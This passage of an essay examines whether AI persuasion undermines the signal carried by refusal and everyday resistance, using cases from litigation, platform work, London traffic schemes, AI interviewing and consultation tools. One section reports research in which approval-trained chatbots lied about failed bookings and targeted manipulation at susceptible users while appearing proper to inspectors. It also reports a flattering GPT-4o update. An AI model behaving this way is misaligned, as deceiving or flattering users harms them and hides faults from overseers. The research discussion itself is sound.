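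The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to settlement on broader grounds in *Against Settlement* (1984). He compared it to plea bargaining, in which defendants give up a trial for a lighter sentence. A poor plaintiff may accept too little because she needs money at once, so her consent is weak evidence that the result is fair. Fiss also argued that courts exist to interpret and enforce values that belong to everyone, such as racial equality, and not just to end disputes between two parties. A judge can't interpret or enforce those values in a case that has settled, so the injustice may remain even if the parties are at peace.

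Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss wrongly treats justice as something people receive from the government. People who have to go on living together may do better by repairing their relationship than by winning a judgment. Carrie Menkel-Meadow argued in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) that a dispute belongs first to the people in it, and that they can agree on things a court would never order, such as an apology or a new way of working together. These replies are strong where a dispute concerns only the two sides, but much weaker in a dispute over a car roof, because thousands of other drivers have an interest in the case and no part in the negotiation.

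In these lawsuits the company usually knows about the fault, but secrecy hides it from the customers and regulators who might force a repair. The company is still under some financial pressure to fix it, since every settlement costs money and a thousand of them may cost more than stronger roofs. An AI system that talked injured drivers out of suing would remove that pressure too.

### Chatbots trained on approval

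Users' ratings can alert a company to faults in its chatbot. But if the company trains the chatbot to earn good ratings, the ratings may improve without the chatbot getting better. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as travel booking and therapy-style conversation. Some models learned to report that a failed booking had succeeded, and others encouraged users' harmful habits.

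In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An inspector sampling ordinary conversations would have found little wrong. Extra safety training and filtering sometimes helped, but sometimes only made the manipulation subtler. Because another AI model played all the users, the experiment showed that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people.

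Something similar happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training, and later said this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in tests before the release had liked the new version. A few expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. After the release, users posted absurd examples of the flattery online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

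This correction came quickly because people compared their conversations in public, and it helped that the flattery was easy to recognize. If a chatbot misled each person about a different aspect of a pension scheme, they would have much less in common to ridicule.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for subtler effects. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and find those that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to distort beliefs severely, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still. These conversations were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user apparently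 sent it word for word.

Users rated potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. But they gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted on Claude's judgment or words, sometimes with regret. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, however, still gave good ratings. This resembles the finding that assistants which were always wrong persuaded people well until somebody showed those people the right answers. Approval scores are nearly useless for catching a mistake unless the user later notices it.

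The study classified conversations by their potential effects, and there was seldom evidence of what happened afterwards. These users also weren't refusing a planner's scheme. Most had gone to Claude for help, and nobody had told Claude to persuade them.

Chatbots can also make people surer of what they already think. *Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, who were nearly three times as likely to say that social media had made them doubt their beliefs as to say that AI had. Yet 77% wanted AI to do more to offer other views and correct them. A chatbot that only agreed with people would strengthen their objections to a scheme, whether or not those objections were sound. But talking to AI doesn't have to keep people away from each other. Slachmuijlder also reports two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel with 1,035 American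 adults, who were more willing to talk to humans who disagreed with them after a chatbot had listened carefully and challenged their politics.

### Workers who game the software

The best contrary evidence comes from platform work. Companies such as Uber use software to assign jobs, set pay and monitor millions of workers, and the workers still find ways round it. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their Uber and Lyft apps at the same time for a few minutes so that the software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. The next year, delivery drivers in Chicago hung phones in trees near Whole Foods shops, apparently so that Amazon's software would treat them as the nearest drivers and offer them work first.

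Companies have mostly responded to such tricks by trying to stop them. When researchers described coordinated log-offs in 2017, Uber said that it did not permit them and had technical safeguards to prevent them. The drivers at the airport said they logged off together because Uber and Lyft paid them too little. A safeguard against coordinated log-offs would remove the evidence of that complaint without changing the pay.

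In 2020, Uber began showing drivers in California a passenger's destination and the approximate pay before they accepted a trip. Drivers used this information to turn down bad trips. Uber had an exact count of these refusals and responded by withdrawing the feature in 2021. It said that a third of drivers were declining more than 80% of requests, making the service unreliable.

The company soon ran short of drivers as passengers returned after the pandemic. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, began driving for Uber himself under a shortened name, and found that the app penalized him for rejecting trips. In 2022 Uber started showing destinations and pay in advance across much of the United States. Khosrowshahi learned something by driving that the company had not learned from its refusal figures, but the shortage gave Uber a pressing reason to act on it. The results for drivers were also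 mixed, since many complain that Uber now sets their pay by a formula they can't see.

Evasion can even make a bad rule look reasonable. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described food-delivery riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet their deadlines. Because they arrived on time, the platforms' software treated the deadlines as achievable and later set shorter ones. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. The platforms had years of data on every delivery, but they made changes only after a journalist had asked riders how they met the deadlines and the article had spread. Ele.me then let customers offer riders five or ten extra minutes, and Meituan promised eight minutes of flexibility.

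These cases count against the idea that software can end everyday resistance. They count less against the third premise, because the apps mostly use orders, bonuses and penalties, and do little to convince drivers that the pay is fair. Journalists and researchers also notice clever tricks more readily than they notice the many drivers who accept whatever the app offers, so such stories don't show how much resistance the software has already removed.

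### London's low-traffic neighbourhoods

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, several inner London councils closed residential streets to through traffic to reduce pollution and encourage walking and cycling. They introduced these low-traffic neighbourhoods as experiments and consulted residents afterwards. Many residents were furious, and they organized on Twitter and Facebook.

Powell (2024), in *Data-based frictions in civic action*, analysed posts in a Facebook group that discussed opposition to the schemes. The councils had justified the closures with data on traffic and air quality. Residents who felt ignored came to regard all government data as illegitimate, gathered their own evidence, and began to see themselves as shut out by an elite. Powell argues that strong feelings turn into hostility when a consultation has no place for them.

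A later case in the borough of Lambeth supports part of this. Residents of West Dulwich sent the council a 53-page document explaining their objections to a planned scheme. The council went ahead without properly considering the document. It had to answer for this only after a lawsuit, in which the High Court ruled in May 2025 that the failure made the decision unlawful.

The opposition was poor evidence that low-traffic neighbourhoods fail at their own aims. Research in *Injury Prevention* in 2025 found about a third fewer road injuries inside London's low-traffic neighbourhoods than would otherwise have been expected. The opposition was better evidence of unfair treatment, and sometimes of local harm. For example, Lambeth suspended another scheme, in Streatham Wells, in March 2024 after severe delays to buses on the main road nearby.

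Powell's study has no comparison with councils that consulted people first, and an opposition group on Facebook is likely to attract the angriest residents. No AI system tried to calm them. A council with a chatbot could have let every resident object at any length, and many might have felt better. But if they had later discovered that nobody with power over the scheme had read their objections, they would all have shared a new grievance against the council.

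## Whether AI could report objections better than resistance did

Everyday resistance was a poor way to inform planners. The Kedah tithe office received damp rice, but Scott had to live among the farmers and ask them to learn what they thought of the tithe. Farmers in Vietnam and China evaded collective farming for decades before it ended, and many went hungry in the meantime. An AI system that talked with every objector could record each person's reasons in their own words and send them to the planner the same day. The argument's fifth premise, that nothing makes up for the loss of refusal, would then be false.

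Reporting objections through AI works only if people tell the system their real reasons, those reasons reach someone with power over the scheme, and that person has some cause to act.

### Interviews by the thousand

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that in one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Claude asked a set list of questions and chose follow-ups based on the answers. At that speed, a ministry could interview every household in a large province before planting began, so a shortage of interviewers is no longer a good excuse for not asking. The participants were active users of Anthropic's product, and the interview asked about hopes before fears, so their answers don't represent the public.

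AI interviewers also get fuller answers than forms do. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had an AI system ask 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning. Respondents wrote 142% more words to the AI than in an ordinary text box. They mentioned pets as often as religion and spirituality, which the researchers would have found hard to predict. Similarly, a ministry's form that asked only about yields and prices would not reveal that a farmer needs straw for her buffalo.

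Interviews that draw more text do not always give better evidence. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews with either a person or a small AI model. The AI model asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text, but only the students it interviewed skipped questions. Some evidence suggests that people mean what they say in AI interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study of why people stay out of the stock market, in which answers to an AI interviewer predicted people's choices in a survey eight months later.

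### Confiding in a persuader

Some people tell a machine things they would keep from a person. Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. Among those who preferred the AI interviewer, a recurring reason was that it did not judge them. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that some participants shared more because no human was listening, while others made less effort for the same reason.

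A tithe evader has more to lose than these volunteers and would want to know who could read the conversation. One participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) was wary of confiding in a chatbot because a person might forget, but "a chatbot will never forget". *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a paper on an AI tool that helps workers reflect on their meetings, warns that people may censor themselves if employers can see what they write. Chinese social media users already censor themselves when they fear the police.

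A sympathetic manner can overcome some of this caution, at least for a while. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they told chatbots more when the chatbots seemed empathetic. But one felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem. A farmer might describe her flooded plot to a sympathetic chatbot, but if the same rice arrives next spring, she has little reason to describe it again.

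Trying to persuade people also interferes with hearing their objections. Geiecke and Jaravel instructed their interviewer never to suggest an answer and to make people feel any view was welcome. A system meant to persuade a farmer to plant rice has nearly the opposite job, and within a few replies she may be discussing her bank loan instead of the water. A ministry could reduce this problem by having one system ask for objections and store the answers before another tries to change anyone's mind.

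The record of what changed people's minds would be less reliable than the record of their objections. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, studied 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Those who debated it could not accurately judge how much it had influenced them. So a farmer who explains why she planted the rice may honestly give the wrong reason. The chatbot's stated position changed much more than the participants' opinions did. If the ministry's system came to concede that the rice would rot on a particular plot, that would be one of the most useful entries in the record.

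### What gets lost in the summary

No minister will read 80,000 interviews, so software has to condense them. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for finding themes in conversations with Claude, gives an example in which analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. To protect privacy, the tool drops themes that only a few people raise, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of dropping those found in fewer than 50 conversations. A ministry that used this cutoff would lose the complaints of all 20 households along the river.

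AI models are much better at identifying which side people are on than why they are on it. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food-aid benefits. The models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. When they had to choose a comment's main argument from an expert's list of 17 categories, they agreed with human labels 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. When they could invent their own categories, all four agreed on the theme of 1.4% of the comments.

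Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a comment can make several points. But the label can determine whether a planner learns anything useful. A convenience-store worker objected that shops would have to keep fixed quantities of perishable food on display, and that some of it would spoil. One model labelled this "inventory waste", while two others chose "small business impact". Officials who read the first label might reconsider the quantities, but from the second they would learn only that small shops were unhappy, which they probably expected.

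A fault that affects few people will also produce a minority objection, and AI summaries represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on two questions, with 1,000 written opinions on each. Another AI model scored how well the summaries represented people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for people who thought they held a minority view were up to 0.08 lower than for everyone else on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on a question about AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the scores matched human judgments only moderately, and the experiment does not show whether a gap of this size would make an official overlook anything.

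*DOCKET* (2026) gives planners a good reason not to replace interviews with AI predictions of what people would say. It compares real comments on proposed American regulations with AI-written comments meant to reflect the same kinds of people. About 60% of the AI's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of the human claims, and only 0.8% of the AI's claims came from experience. Such predictions would leave out things like a farmer's knowledge of where the water stands in October.

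### Tools for finding common ground

Minorities did better in an experiment that let people correct the summary. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2023 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and selects the most popular statements. The members vote on those statements and criticize the winner, and the system revises it.

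*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The first statements weighted minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave those views more weight. This suggests that letting objectors read and correct the summary before it goes to the minister would be an easy way to improve a persuasion record.

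But the system looks for statements that everyone can accept, which may not be what a planner needs to hear. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A group with one riverside farmer might unanimously endorse a statement welcoming the new rice "with attention to local conditions", and the ministry would still not know about the flooding. The discussions also left groups less divided, so such a mediator could end objections as well as report them. Some people will not take part at all. In another study, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, participants were less willing to join an AI-run discussion, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

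On Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan used in deciding how to regulate Uber, people vote on one another's short statements instead of conversing, and the software groups those who vote alike. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an analysis of 119 Polis consultations, found that organizers had a great deal of control over the results. They chose the opening statements, decided who heard about the consultation and could reject statements that participants submitted. Participants had access to less than half of the statements, and the software could report only two to five groups of opinion. Twenty riverside households in a district of 1,000 would probably not get a group of their own. But organizers often let outsiders download the votes, so Gelauff could check what the official reports had left out.

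### When AI writes the objections

By making objections easier to submit, AI also helps people who want to swamp a planner with them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that public offices rely on the effort of writing a comment or an appeal to keep the number low enough for staff to read. After the 2020 election, activists flooded American election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. AI lets one person produce thousands of different, plausible submissions. If officials use AI to sort them, its mistakes will affect whose objections get read.

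Flooding also makes each objection weaker evidence. A rival seed company could generate as many complaints about good rice as about bad rice, which would push the likelihood ratio of a complaint towards 1. Refusal is harder to fake, because a household that keeps its old rice gives up whatever the new rice offers. Even a detailed record of complaints is more convincing when officials can compare it with what people planted.

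Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think consultations like Polis are harder to flood, because participants vote on statements and volume counts for less. Panels of randomly selected citizens are another option, since impostors can't volunteer for them. Both still need to verify that each participant is a real person. The agriculture ministry would have less trouble, because it knows which households received its seed and its system contacts them. Flooding is a greater danger to open consultations, which people might need most if they don't trust the ministry's record.

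### Who has to act on the record

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workers and managers discussed AI stand-ins for managers and hoped that these agents would pass complaints upwards more impartially than people do. One worker expected to feel that someone was listening "and they will do something about it". However, someone other than the agent usually has to act on the complaint.

Open complaint can correct a scheme. In the early 2000s, Americans objected that the rules for allocating donated kidneys discriminated against some patients. Tessler and colleagues describe how public consultations led to a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised, though the process took 20 years. AI might have collected and summarized those objections in weeks, which could have saved some of that time, though it could not have made the hard choices between patients.

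Written objections work best where the law requires officials to answer them. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if they don't. Najera and colleagues cite research showing that agencies routinely adjust their proposals after reading comments. No similar requirement makes a planner answer the objections in a persuasion record, because the planner owns the record and may prefer not to look at it. The planner could also use it to write better arguments for next year, or to find the people most likely to organize opposition. More detailed evidence might not have made Vietnam's leaders give up collective farming any sooner.

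### Five safeguards

As a modest safeguard, the ministry could publish how many people the system persuaded and how many still refuse. The two figures add up to the original number of objectors. But an office that wanted to look successful could record a worried farmer as having "asked a question". Some people who agreed will not have planted, and a system that answers objections before anyone raises them won't know whom it persuaded. The ministry would have to define "persuaded" in advance and publish people's reasons too.

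A random comparison group avoids most of these problems. Suppose the ministry chooses 100 of the district's 1,000 households by lot and keeps the system away from them. As before, 10% of households object to sound rice and 30% to faulty rice. The difficult case was the one in which 3% still refused after persuasion and the ministry couldn't tell why. With a comparison group, it would expect these numbers of refusals:

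| | 100 households left alone | 900 households the system contacts | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rice, and the system wins over 70% of objectors | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| Faulty rice, and the system wins over 90% of objectors | 30 | 27 | 57 |

The 900 households look the same in both cases, but the other 100 do not. Real numbers would vary by chance, so suppose 25 of the 100 refuse. The likelihood ratio is then

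3²⁵ × (7/9)⁷⁵ ≈ 5,500,

which makes a fault almost certain if the ministry started out undecided. The two explanations are about equally likely when between 18 and 19 households refuse. If the ministry treated 19 or more refusals as a sign of a fault, it would be wrong only about once in 200 times, whether the rice was sound or faulty.

The comparison also measures how persuasive the system is. If 30% of the households left alone refuse, about 270 of the other 900 would have refused without persuasion. Only 27 still do, so the system has won over about 90% of objectors.

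Leaving some households unpersuaded does little harm in the case of rice. If the variety is sound, about 7 households miss out on a better crop, and if it is faulty, about 27 avoid a bad one. For a vaccine in an epidemic, leaving 7 children unprotected would be much more serious. A health ministry might choose a smaller group, or ask everyone for a decision first and delay persuasion by a week.

Another difficulty is that households the system leaves alone may hear its arguments from neighbours it contacts. The ministry could leave out whole villages, but people in the same village tend to make similar decisions. If it chose five villages of 20 households, and decisions within a village had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 households would provide only about as much evidence as 34 that decided independently.

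Local faults are also hard to detect with a random comparison group. If the rice fails only for the 20 households along the river, about 2 of them will be in the group. Even if both refuse, the ministry should expect about 12 refusals instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because a count of refusals doesn't reveal people's reasons, the ministry would have to ask for them, which an AI interviewer could do.

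The comparison group adds little leverage, because when the rice is faulty, only 57 households in the district (5.7%) refuse it, far below the 20% at which the ministry would miss its planting target. The government could compensate by setting a rule in advance that the ministry must reconsider any variety that more than 20 of the group's 100 households refuse. At these rates, the rule would trigger a needless review for fewer than one in 1,000 sound varieties and miss about one in 60 faulty ones. But someone outside the ministry would have to enforce the rule.

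Helping objectors find one another would directly restore some of their leverage. After the farmer mentions flooding, the system could offer to put her in touch with others who have the same complaint, if they all agree. In the hamlet where ten households were each waiting for someone else to speak first, this might be enough to start a public complaint. It would also expose them if the planner punished organizers, so they would need a way to meet without the planner seeing their names. The system would help unjust resistance just as readily. White parents who opposed desegregation found each other easily, and it would have been wrong to make that easier.

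Independent access would make it harder for a planner to ignore the record quietly. Comments on proposed American regulations are public by law, so *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) could examine how the Environmental Protection Agency responded to them without the agency's permission. Anthropic's interview records are private. Its staff can see them if they need to for their work, and the company may share the data with outside researchers or journalists it selects, subject to participants' choices. There are good reasons not to publish everything, since many people discussing a tithe would confess to evading it. A reasonable compromise seems to be an auditor who could read the full record but had no power to fine participants and a duty not to name them.

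The last safeguard is to let people refuse without a penalty. If the farmer can keep her old rice without losing a loan or a place on an official list, she no longer has to hide her objection out of fear, and the ministry still needs her cooperation. Her field also lets everyone compare the old rice with the new. The system should also stop contacting anyone who says no, because endless messages, however friendly, can become a penalty too.

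A government can't make taxes or school desegregation optional, but it can protect people who object while requiring them to comply. The tithe office could promise that nothing a farmer told its chatbot would lead to a prosecution, and let an outside body punish officials who broke the promise. The office would then still learn what farmers objected to, but farmers would lose the leverage that resistance gave them. Where a scheme can be optional, a right to refuse it lets people keep that leverage and still shows the government that they object.

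### What the law covers

European law comes closest to restricting a persuader. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers governments as well as companies. A related ban covers systems that harmfully exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

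A system that lied to the farmer about how long the rice could survive under water might well break this law if she lost her crop, and so might one that frightened an indebted farmer with hints about the bank. But the Act rightly leaves plenty of room for honest persuasion. A system that reminded a devout man of his duty to pay the tithe would probably be legal, even if the tithe never reached the poor. A system might also be legal if it made only true claims, or if the harm to each person was too small to count as significant.

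The bans also concern how a system influences someone, not what happens to the objection afterwards. They don't require a planner to count the people the system persuaded, keep a comparison group or pass a complaint to anyone who could fix the scheme. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues criticize the AI Act and similar frameworks more broadly for providing only limited tools to assess harms that emerge from many individually acceptable uses of AI.

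Other laws fill some of the gaps. EU data protection law generally lets the farmer ask for the data an organization holds about her, but not for her neighbours' data, so she could read her own complaint without learning that hundreds of others had made it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, which would not normally include a ministry's chatbot. In the United States, the duty to answer comments applies to proposed federal rules, not to conversations about a rule already in force. A company that had honestly talked a thousand European customers out of the same complaint could often delete the conversations. Data protection law might even encourage this, because organizations are not supposed to keep personal data longer than they need it.
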